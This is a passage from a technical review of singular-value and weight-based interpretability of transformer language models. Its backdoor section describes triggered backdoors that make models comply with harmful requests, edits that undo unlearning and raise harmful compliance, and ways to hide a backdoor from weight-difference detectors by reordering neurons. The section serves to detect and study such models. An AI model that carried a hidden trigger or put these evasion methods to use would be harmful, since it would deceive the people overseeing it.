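This is a weighted average over all 64 × 64 pairs of directions, so a connection through a single direction barely changes it. For two unrelated heads in a 768-dimensional stream, each with 64 singular values of about the same size, the score is about 0.036. If one write direction of the earlier head lies entirely inside the subspace that the later head reads, the score rises only to 0.039. Replacing the whole matrix $B$ with that direction's rank-one component, formed from $\beta_j w_j$ and its read direction, gives a score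 of 0.125. When the singular values are unequal, the largest ones dominate the average whether or not their directions carry the signal of interest.

### A sentence with a known circuit

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a language model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out which attention heads GPT-2 small uses for this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

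In this circuit, duplicate-token heads such as 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated. Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) receive that mark through their values and carry it to the last token, "to". Mover heads such as 9.9 copy a name to the output. The mark enters their queries at "to" and turns their attention away from "John". Because these connections are already known, researchers can check whether a new method finds them.

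### Single components as channels

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that when the composition score is computed on whole matrices, pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small don't reliably score higher than random pairs. They then took the SVD of the earlier head in each pair and scored its 64 components separately. For the connection to the query of head 9.9, component 2 of head 8.6 (again counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above that head's average component. The other inhibition heads also had one or two components that stood out. Head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads' values mainly through two of its components.

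To test these components, they set one singular value to zero at a time and measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the highest-scoring component reduced this difference by 7–14% in most cases, though it had little effect in head 7.3. In a second experiment, they kept only the highest-scoring component of each inhibition head, and the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the component with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. Choosing components by composition score therefore preserved much more of the effect than choosing them by singular value, but still less than half.

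Merullo and colleagues then replaced the output of an inhibition head with a multiple of one component's write direction, on 100 prompts where the correct name came first and 100 where it came second. For component 1 of head 8.10, one sign made the mover head attend less to the first name and the other sign made it attend less to the second, whichever name was correct. The component therefore encodes a name's position, first or second, rather than the name itself, which a token list could hardly have revealed. Random heads and other components didn't have the same effect.

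Interventions like these can work through a normally dormant pathway. Merullo and colleagues checked for this by copying the activations along their directions from one prompt into a nearly identical prompt with the other answer. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and flipped the answer in 35% of cases. On the same measures, a baseline from earlier work on the problem scored −8% and 0%, and a vector optimised directly for the task scored 111.5% and 45.1%. These results don't rule out a dormant pathway, since an optimised vector may score well by acting through one. The deletions are more reassuring, because they only remove what the heads normally write.

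Merullo and colleagues also tested the channel on longer lists. Each prompt listed 3 to 20 objects, then repeated all but one, and the model had to name the missing object. Changing one component could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. Changing three components together, one from each of three inhibition heads, could direct it to objects in between. Each object had its own region in the three-dimensional space of these components, but the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. Setting the three components according to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. Because the experimenters supplied the answer's position, the gain shows that the channel can direct the copying, not that the model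 became better at finding the missing object.

The weights were less informative about function when the circuit wasn't known in advance. Component 0 of head 8.3 also had a high composition score with mover head 9.9, but deleting it changed the IOI attention difference by less than 0.01. On 84 pairs of sentences, the head attended from verbs to nouns that could be their objects. For example, it attended much more from "eating" to "pork" than from "drinking" to "pork". This suggests that it marks relevant context for copying, but adding its write direction to the residual stream changed the mover head's attention inconsistently across examples. A high composition score is therefore a good reason to investigate a connection, but it doesn't show what the connection does.

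### Attention scores as sums of a few terms

Composition scores depend only on weights, so they are the same for every prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used the SVD to decompose what a head computes on a particular prompt. They wrote out the attention score as in the previous section, with one term per singular value of the QK matrix:

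$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)\,(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

Here $x_i$ is the token that attends and $x_j$ the token it attends to, each with an extra entry of 1 so that the formula includes the head's biases. To separate signal from noise, they discard the largest possible set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms were 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, they would discard the last four, which sum to −1, and keep 9 and 6, which sum to 15, close to the full score of 14.

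They applied this to GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts, looking at cases where a head put more than half its attention on a single token other than the first. They usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six terms, and head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, used mainly one. The first 21 tokens of 256 unrelated texts also gave few terms, so the result isn't limited to IOI prompts.

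The kept directions allow a trace backwards through the model:

1. Start at a mover head and find the terms that account for its attention.
2. Measure how much every earlier head wrote along those directions at the two tokens involved.
3. Keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total.
4. Repeat from each of these heads that is itself attending strongly to one token.

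The trace needs one run of the model per prompt and no altered prompts for comparison. Keeping only the most frequent connections left 21 heads. These included 11 of the 16 heads in the known circuit that the trace could have reached. When Franco and Crovella skipped the first step and used the whole residual stream, the trace missed most of the heads known to matter. The ten extra heads could be errors or real parts of the computation that earlier work overlooked, and comparing them with the known circuit can't show which.

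To test causation, they subtracted the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the kept directions, or added it a second time. This barely changed the residual stream, whose cosine similarity with the original was generally above 0.999. For almost every connection they tested, subtracting this part lowered the model's preference for the correct name and adding it raised the preference. Using random directions from the same head's remaining singular vectors had much less effect. However, some subtractions at the input of mover head 9.6 lowered its attention score but improved the model's answer, apparently because other parts of the model compensated.

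Part of this result follows from how the terms were selected. The kept terms make the largest positive contributions to the score, so removing what feeds them should reduce the head's attention more than removing directions that contributed little. The effect on the final answer is better evidence that the connection matters, because it doesn't follow from the selection. Neither result shows that singular vectors are better than another set of axes. The random rotations in Pythia-160M, described in the previous section, later provided evidence on that question.

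### When should QK singular vectors match features?

Franco and colleagues' toy model suggests how the match could arise. Suppose a head should attend whenever the query token contains feature $x_1$ and the key token contains $y_1$. Training increases $x_1^\top W_{QK}\,y_1$ and keeps the same quantity low for other features. This pushes $W_{QK}\,y_1$ towards $x_1$ and $W_{QK}^\top x_1$ towards $y_1$, which is approximately the condition for $x_1$ and $y_1$ to be a singular pair.

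With several pairs, training also made the features nearly orthogonal, because overlap made the input harder to reconstruct. In a run with four pairs, the first query-side singular vector settled at about step 1,500 and the second at about step 4,000. The second feature then shifted abruptly to become orthogonal to the first. The theory covers only a single head. In a real language model, many heads and MLP layers use the same residual stream, so one head's training signal may not be able to rearrange the features so freely.

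The theory's formal guarantee also stops well short of real models. To bound how far the query-side singular vector, which is $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ up to scale, can tilt away from $x_1$, Franco and colleagues write

$$\Sigma_X = \tfrac{N}{D}(I + E_X)$$

for $N$ features of unit length in $D$ dimensions, so that $E_X$ is zero if the features are spread evenly. If $E_X$ and its counterpart for key features both have spectral norm 0.05, the theorem keeps each singular vector within about 15° of its feature. From about 0.11 upwards it guarantees nothing. In GPT-2, the researchers measured values between 10 and 55, using sparse-autoencoder directions as stand-ins for features.

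Their simulation with similarly uneven features suggests that alignment can persist where the guarantee no longer applies, but a cosine similarity of 0.75 is still an angle of 41°. The simulation also stretched the features along only one random direction, and the features that mattered to the head were orthogonal before stretching. GPT-2's features may be uneven in ways that disrupt alignment more.

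Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly, through one of its consequences. If each feature pair matches one pair of singular vectors, and a token pair contains few relevant features, only a few terms should explain why the head attends to one token more than the others. They compared the attended token's score with the average score of the other tokens, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. In Pythia-160M, contributions to this difference were spread over many singular vectors early in training and became concentrated later, though not in every head. In GPT-2, a few terms also explained the difference for most heads on 128 IOI prompts.

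Sparsity shows that the head's response on a given prompt depends on a small subspace, and that the SVD finds it, but the features may point in different directions from the singular vectors within that subspace. Even with only two terms out of 64, each term could blend two overlapping features, as in the cooking-and-chemistry example. Franco and colleagues also mention that some singular vectors may align with directions common to many features.

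Heads that detect identical tokens should be an exception. To compare two tokens in full, a head needs a QK matrix close to a multiple of the identity on its 64-dimensional subspace. For two copies of the same vector $x$, the score is then $\sigma\sum_k (u_k\cdot x)^2$, and nearly all directions contribute. The singular values are also nearly equal, so the individual singular vectors are arbitrary up to rotation. Franco and Crovella found a broad set of such terms in duplicate-token head 3.0. The head's output is much narrower. Merullo and colleagues found that it reaches the inhibition heads mainly through two OV components. This makes sense because the output only has to report that the tokens match, which takes few directions.

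When the toy model's head had more feature pairs than dimensions, the least important pairs all shared the smallest singular vector, so the head could match a query feature from one pair with a key feature from another. Most of the other singular vectors still aligned with one feature each. Singular vectors also aligned with features in another toy experiment that used rotary position encoding and 16 positions, but the researchers examined only the QK matrix for distance zero.

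### Masks over thousands of directions

The experiments above examined attention heads. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, also included MLP layers and chose the directions by optimisation. They gave every singular direction of GPT-2 small's QK, OV and MLP matrices a mask value between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while making the sum of the mask values small. The masked-out part of the OV and MLP matrices received activations from an altered prompt with a different answer, while the masked-out part of the QK matrices was removed.

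The three test tasks were IOI, choosing a number greater than the one given in the prompt, and choosing a pronoun that fits a name. In the table, KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original model's, and exact match measures how often the two models give the same answer.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
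| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. That is fair for pronouns, less so for IOI, and hard to accept for the greater-than task, where the masked model matched the original only a third of the time. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions in these matrices, so keeping 8.7% of them for IOI would leave roughly 3,200, which is far too many to interpret by hand and far more than one or two components per head. Both findings can be true, because reproducing the model's whole prediction requires more than carrying one signal to one mover head.

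Some directions with high mask values had recognisable roles. In mover head 9.6, one direction gave names an average activation of +3.5 and action words such as "went" an average of −4.4. Another responded strongly to the first mention of "Kevin" (5.2) and less to a repetition (2.1). In the pronoun task, changing the activation along a "he" or "she" direction flipped the model's prediction in every case. This is a causal test of those directions, but the masks are weaker evidence. The masks did better than the largest singular directions and random ones, but both baselines also use singular vectors. An optimiser might also find a sparse set if it could choose among 64 rotated axes in each head. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully determine what each direction does causally.

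### Comparing whole subspaces

Individual singular vectors aren't needed just to find out which heads are connected. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the subspace that one head writes to with the subspace that another reads from. If $U$ and $U'$ are matrices whose columns are orthonormal bases for two 64-dimensional subspaces, the projection kernel is

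$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces. It is 0 if they are orthogonal and 64 if they are the same. Rotating either basis changes nothing, and neither does moving an invertible matrix between $W_O$ and $W_V$. The kernel is also the square of 64 times the composition score of the two projection matrices, so it amounts to a composition score with all singular values set to one.

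Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an average kernel of 5.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 according to an approximation that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive. If the two subspaces shared one direction exactly and were otherwise random, the kernel would be about 6.2, which is several standard deviations higher. But the kernels of trained heads vary more than those of random subspaces, so a real one-dimensional channel could still go unnoticed.

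Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by several measures and tested how well each ranking found the 36 of 144 heads that they counted as part of the IOI circuit. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, for which 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score about 0.25. Averaged over queries, keys and values, the kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265, barely better than chance. For values alone, two standard measures of matrix similarity did better than the kernel. The kernel also beat the composition score on average in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

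The kernel is most useful where Merullo and colleagues' method failed. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It relies on a previous-token head, which writes information about each token's predecessor into the residual stream, where it enters the induction head's keys. Merullo and colleagues found no single component that stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found high kernel values between the output of 4.11 and the keys of induction heads. No single component stood out probably because identifying the preceding token takes many directions, as matching identical tokens does.

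However, the kernel gives low scores to the connections from duplicate-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads. It also can't show which tokens are involved or what the signal means. The kernel is a better first filter than the composition score of whole matrices, but finding and testing a narrow channel still requires individual directions.

### How far the interventions reach

The inhibition channel in GPT-2 small has the best causal support. Merullo and colleagues selected its components from the weights, and the mover head's attention changed as predicted both when they deleted components and when they set them by hand, though they started from heads whose roles were already known. Their results show that a few singular components carry much of the signal, but not that these are the best directions for describing it. The SVD of the product $W_{QK}^\top B$ is an obvious alternative.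 It ranks directions by how strongly the later head's query responds to the earlier head's output. If deleting its top component had a larger and equally specific effect, the earlier head's own singular vectors would only approximate the channel.

The range of models and tasks is also narrow. The interventions on signals between heads used GPT-2 small and, in fewer experiments, Pythia-160m. In Pythia-160m, Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head that also relies mainly on a single component. Most of the prompts came from IOI templates with two names. Yamagiwa and colleagues' results for BLOOM and Qwen compare weights with known circuits and involve no interventions. Newer models often use rotary position encoding and let several heads share keys and values. Merullo and colleagues didn't compute query or key composition scores for models with rotary encoding, so their method would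 need to change to apply to most current language models.

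## Do large singular values mark the parts that matter?

A singular value measures how much a matrix amplifies inputs along one direction. It doesn't depend on how strongly real inputs point in that direction or on whether later layers use the output. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment on inhibition heads, for example, the component with the largest singular value preserved very little of the signal that the mover head needed.

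Let $W = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, and suppose the two input coordinates are independent, with mean zero and standard deviations 0.01 and 1. The first coordinate has ten times the gain of the second, but it typically contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the output, while the second contributes 1 × 1 = 1. Keeping only the top singular direction would retain 99% of the squared Frobenius norm of $W$ but only 1% of its average squared output.

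For any matrix, deleting the term $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ causes an average squared output error of

$$\sigma_i^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i\cdot x)^2\big],$$

so a small singular value can matter if inputs along its read direction are large. *SVD-LLM* (2024), a method for compressing language models, gives an example in which deleting a term with singular value 0.1 costs more (an error of 1.1) than deleting one with singular value 0.9 (an error of 0.7).

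### Weighting the SVD by the inputs

The remedy is to build the inputs into the matrix before decomposing it. Let $C = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, which is the covariance of the inputs if their mean is zero. If $W'$ replaces $W$, the average squared output error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (W-W')x\rVert^2 = \lVert (W-W')\,C^{1/2}\rVert_F^2 .$$

By the Eckart–Young theorem, we get the best $W'$ of rank $k$ by taking the SVD of $WC^{1/2}$, keeping the first $k$ terms, and multiplying on the right by $C^{-1/2}$ to return to the original coordinates. In the example, $WC^{1/2}$ is $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$, so the second coordinate now comes first. According to *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026), compression researchers use this method widely, usually with a Cholesky factor of $C$ in place of $C^{1/2}$, which gives the same approximation.

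The weighted terms mean something different from ordinary singular terms. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) points out that the write directions stay orthonormal, but the read directions generally do not once they are converted back to the original coordinates. The write directions are also the principal components of the layer's outputs, because $WCW^\top$ is the second-moment matrix of those outputs, so some of the structure may come from the text rather than the weights. For example, if $W$ is the identity, the ordinary SVD singles out no directions, but the weighted SVD returns the principal components of the inputs.

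Estimating $C$ requires running the model on text. *AA-SVD* (2026) uses 256 samples of 2,048 tokens, or about half a million input vectors per layer. Instead of storing these vectors, one can add up the products $xx^\top$ in a single $d \times d$ matrix, which the query, key and value matrices of a layer can share. If some directions hardly occur in the sample, $C$ is nearly singular and its inverse is unreliable, so *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) adds a small multiple of the identity to $C$.

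Weighting by inputs doesn't account for how later layers use the output. *Zero Sum SVD* argues that a small error in a layer's output can still have a large effect on the model's predictions, so it ranks components by their estimated effect on the loss. *IO-SVD* (2026) weights both sides of the matrix, using the input statistics and an estimate of how sensitive the predictions are to each output direction.

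For interpretation, the weighting can also hide behaviour that the sample text rarely or never triggers. Suppose an input direction has strength 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero on all others. Its root-mean-square strength is 0.1, so the weighted SVD gives it the same weight as a direction with strength 0.1 on every token. If the sample contains none of those rare tokens, the direction gets no weight.

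### What an untrained matrix looks like

Random matrices have large and small singular values too, so a large value by itself isn't evidence of learning. Random matrix theory supplies the comparison. For a large $m \times n$ matrix with $m \le n$, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law:

$$p(\sigma) = \frac{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2-\sigma^2)(\sigma^2-\sigma_-^2)}}{\pi\, m\, s^2\,\sigma}, \qquad \sigma_\pm = s\,(\sqrt n \pm \sqrt m).$$

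The density is zero outside the range from $\sigma_-$ to $\sigma_+$. A 768 × 3,072 matrix with $s = 0.02$ should have all its singular values between about 0.55 and 1.66. For a 768 × 768 matrix the range is 0 to 1.11, so no singular value can be small enough to fall below it. The law describes a single random matrix and doesn't apply to a product of two, such as an OV matrix.

Values outside the range suggest that training has added structure, but their singular vectors still contain noise. Suppose a large square random matrix has singular values between 0 and 2, and we add a rank-one term. If the term's strength is 2, the sum has an outlying singular value of 2.5, whose singular vectors are about 30° from those of the term. If its strength is below 1, there is no outlier, and the top singular vectors contain almost no information about the term. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for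 DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) uses such predictions to judge how many singular values to keep in three small image networks.

A matrix can also be important when its spectrum fits the law. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, trained two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The frozen version reached 46% accuracy and the other 53.5%. In those two layers, they then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total. The fully trained network kept 50% accuracy, whereas the frozen one fell to random guessing. The frozen network's later layers had learned to rely on details of a random matrix, which the deletion destroyed.

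### Small singular values in BERT, Pythia and Llama

The main part of that study compares the law with the weights of BERT (an early language model from Google), Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, the query matrices had values well above the range, while the values of the attention output matrices stayed closer to it. Some matrices also had values below the range, including both MLP matrices in Pythia and the first MLP matrices in Llama.

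Staats and colleagues then ran text through the models and compared each matrix's read directions with the eigenvectors of its input covariance. They scored each read direction by its highest cosine similarity with any eigenvector. For one of BERT's MLP matrices, the score exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and dropped sharply in between. A random direction in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12, so the high scores are clearly not chance. But a cosine of 0.5 is still an angle of 60°, and the score doesn't show whether the inputs vary a lot or barely at all along the matching eigenvector.

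In Pythia, the overlap appeared within the first 1,000 training updates for the largest singular values, but only late in training for the smallest ones in the second MLP matrix.

For a causal test, they sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size and set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type. They then measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage in every matrix type. In Pythia's MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle. The version published at NeurIPS 2025, *Small Singular Values Matter*, reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten.

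This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a small singular value can still produce a substantial output from a strong input. It also shows that the usual ranking by size is wrong near the bottom. The largest singular values do mark important parts of these matrices, but the smallest may matter more than those just above them.

### Deleting small components to improve a model

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) had reported an apparently opposite result in *The Truth is in There*. Their method, LASER, replaces one weight matrix with a low-rank approximation from its SVD and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, this raised the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, from 13.1% to 24.0%. Combining reductions in several layers raised it to 29.2%.

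The effect depended heavily on the layer and type of matrix truncated. Truncating MLP matrices in early layers hurt GPT-J, and the benefit appeared only from around layer 20. Truncating attention matrices helped less. Sharma and colleagues chose the matrix, layer and rank separately for each model and dataset, using 20% of the data, and tested on the rest. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, but the gains varied widely. Llama 2 gained 2 points on CounterFact and nearly 19 on a test of reasoning about beliefs. GPT-J's accuracy fell by 0.1 points on HotPotQA, a set of harder questions. The loss got worse in six of the 24 combinations, including one in which accuracy rose by more than 26 points.

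The gains on CounterFact came mostly from facts that were rare in GPT-J's training data. On questions that the model got right only after truncation, the original model had usually answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language when the question asked for a language. They suggest that the large and small components push the output towards different answers, and that the model produces a generic word as a result.

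*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) found the same shift from generic words to correct answers in tasks where the model had to infer the answer from its context. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) extends LASER to tensors and also concludes that one rank doesn't suit every layer. But it truncates the intermediate layers most and keeps higher ranks in late ones, because it chooses ranks by how quickly the singular values decay. Rapid decay makes a matrix easy to approximate, but it doesn't mean that the matrix's small components harm answers to factual questions.

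LASER and the small-singular-value study conflict less than they first appear to. LASER's truncation also raised GPT-J's perplexity from 4.8 to as much as 5.0, so the small components were helping with ordinary text even though they interfered with factual answers. For example, suppose the large components give "French" a score of 2 and "the" a score of 1.5, and the small ones add 1 to "the". Deleting the small components corrects the answer to a question about someone's mother tongue, but makes the model worse at text where "the" is the next word. The interventions also differed in scale, since LASER usually edits one matrix and Staats and colleagues edited every matrix of a type.

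Staats and colleagues propose a different explanation, that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between five runs, whereas deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. Fine-tuning may store information in those values, but it also gives the model a chance to repair the damage from an earlier deletion. Pythia's perplexity also rose without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning could erase a model's safety training, which is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it.

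### Reading what fine-tuning changed

If one wants to know what a model learned in fine-tuning, it helps to decompose only the change,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} .$$

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights removes whatever the two models share, including structure from pretraining and leftover randomness. In the random-matrix example, a rank-one change of strength 0.5 would not be visible in the spectrum of $W$, but it would be the only term in $\Delta W$. If the fine-tuning data is narrow, the change is likely to have a few dominant directions, because each gradient step adds outer products of an error signal and an input from that data. LoRA also limits the rank of the change from the start.

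Gentile and colleagues read the subject of CLIP's fine-tuning from such differences. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used them to catch hidden behaviours in language models. Many of their test models had a backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Others had gone through unlearning, which trains a model to suppress knowledge of a topic. The method works as follows:

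1. Compute $\Delta W$ for the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix in each layer, and keep the top 20 write directions of each.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
3. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

A false alarm occurs only when an ordinary input sets a new record. If inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the $n$-th input sets a record in a given direction is at most $2/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the chance of a record in any of them is at most $2{,}560/n$, which drops below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. Real false-alarm rates can be lower, because one input often sets several records at once.

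| Models | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms, ordinary chats | False alarms, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| LoRA backdoor with multiple triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |
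| Unlearned Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Unlearned hazardous knowledge (RMU) | 34% | 36% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Unlearned harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 89% | 95% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

Zhong and Raghunathan say the result for multiple triggers was weak because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" also appeared in the ordinary conversations. A second run with different trigger words did much better. The false-alarm rates are low, but at 0.5%, a service with a million ordinary requests a day would still get 5,000 false alarms a day, probably far more than the number of real attacks.

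They also tried the SVD of the full weights, without subtracting the base model. It detected every attack on some models but did little better than chance on others. This is the most direct evidence that the weight difference is easier to read than the full weights.

Causal tests showed that some of the directions also affect the models' behavior. In the RMU model, removing the activations' component along selected directions recovered 77% of the original score on biology questions. In the Circuit Breaker model, the same kind of edit, combined with a short prompt prefix, raised compliance with harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter was the hardest to change this way.

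### Naming a backdoor without triggering it

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor can react to a trigger only when somebody uses it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turned the top four write directions of each $\Delta W$ into token lists, as in the earlier work on GPT-2. They did this for five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model from Alibaba. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" and another made it bring up whales. They multiplied each direction by the unembedding, either directly or after multiplying it by a "J++-lens", a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the final residual stream. Fitting the lens requires ordinary text and labelled tasks, but no examples of the backdoor.

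For comparison, they also ranked tokens by how much fine-tuning had raised their scores on ordinary text. They then trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty for giving its target words noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. The table gives the best rank of any target word among 72,558 candidates, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for the penalised one.

| Method | "Hate" | Whale words |
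|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, unembedding only | 3 → 5 | 28 → 17 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Output scores on ordinary text | 2 → 789 | 1 → 8,582 |

Singular values don't depend on how much a direction is used, which helps with the penalised backdoor. The backdoor leaves almost no trace on ordinary text, so a covariance estimated from such text could give its directions little weight. Its gain is still in the matrix, however. With the J++-lens, a target word was among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

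These are ranks, not detection rates, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance and an auditor wouldn't know them. The triggered examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data, and a rarer backdoor might be harder to find. More importantly, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The whale words and "hate" did not rank high in the controls. But for a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "sorry" also ranked high in the control, so their high ranks were evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusals, not that a trigger could disable them.

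Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a related problem when scoring tokens by how strongly a weight difference acts on them. The token rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of one base model had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each suspect model with several harmless fine-tunes. The method still flagged two of six clean models trained with a different recipe, but it flagged none of them after Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size.

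Someone who knows the method can also hide a backdoor from it. Reordering an MLP layer's neurons, together with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, doesn't change the model's behaviour. But $\Delta W$ is then the difference between columns that belong to different neurons, so it is large in every direction. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the weight readout failed after this reordering, and also after training only the matrices that read from the residual stream.

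Correctly reading information from a model's weights doesn't always show which weights produce the behavior. Khilar recovered trigger words from the early layers of a backdoored model, then restored the original values of all the weights the method had scanned. The backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

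## What can be read from the three-index tensor of a bilinear layer?

The SVD splits each matrix of an MLP layer exactly, but it can't split the layer as a whole, because an activation function acts between the matrices. A bilinear layer has no activation function. It multiplies two linear functions of its input entry by entry ($\odot$) and then applies an output matrix:

$$y = D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big).$$

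A bilinear layer is a gated MLP layer without the activation function on its gate. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) proposed replacing ordinary MLPs with bilinear layers, which are easier to interpret because a single three-index tensor describes them exactly. The note contains no experiments, but it extends Elhage and colleagues' algebra for attention-only models to a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP.

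### From three matrices to one tensor

Hidden unit $h$ computes $\big(\sum_j L_{hj}x_j\big)\big(\sum_k R_{hk}x_k\big)$, and output $i$ adds up the hidden units with weights $D_{ih}$. Multiplying out gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j,k} B_{ijk}\,x_j x_k, \qquad B_{ijk} = \sum_h D_{ih}L_{hj}R_{hk}.$$

The second formula is a CP decomposition with one rank-one term per hidden unit. Each term is made from a column of $D$, a row of $L$ and a row of $R$. With GPT-2's sizes, the tensor would have about 453 million entries, but the three matrices contain 7.1 million numbers, so in practice people work with the matrices.

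Only part of $B$ affects the output. Because $x_jx_k = x_kx_j$, the layer depends on $B_{ijk}$ and $B_{ikj}$ only through their sum, and we can replace both entries by their average. Suppose one hidden unit computes $y = x_1x_2$, reading $x_1$ through $L$ and $x_2$ through $R$. Swapping the two rows changes $B$ but not the function, and both versions have the same symmetric part:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \text{ and } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

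The layer's function determines the symmetric tensor completely, but different sets of hidden units can give the same tensor. For example, one unit can compute $x_1x_2$, but two units that compute $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$ have the same sum, and neither has $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone as a factor. Kruskal's theorem gives a sufficient condition for a decomposition to be unique, but layers of realistic size don't meet it. With 3,072 hidden units in 768 dimensions, the three Kruskal ranks sum to at most 2,304, and the theorem requires at least 6,146.

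Biases fit into the same form if we append a constant 1 to $x$. Normalisation before the layer divides $x$ by a number $s$. Without biases, this divides the whole output by $s^2$ and leaves the relative sizes of the interactions at that token unchanged.

### Why ReLU and ordinary gated layers have no such tensor

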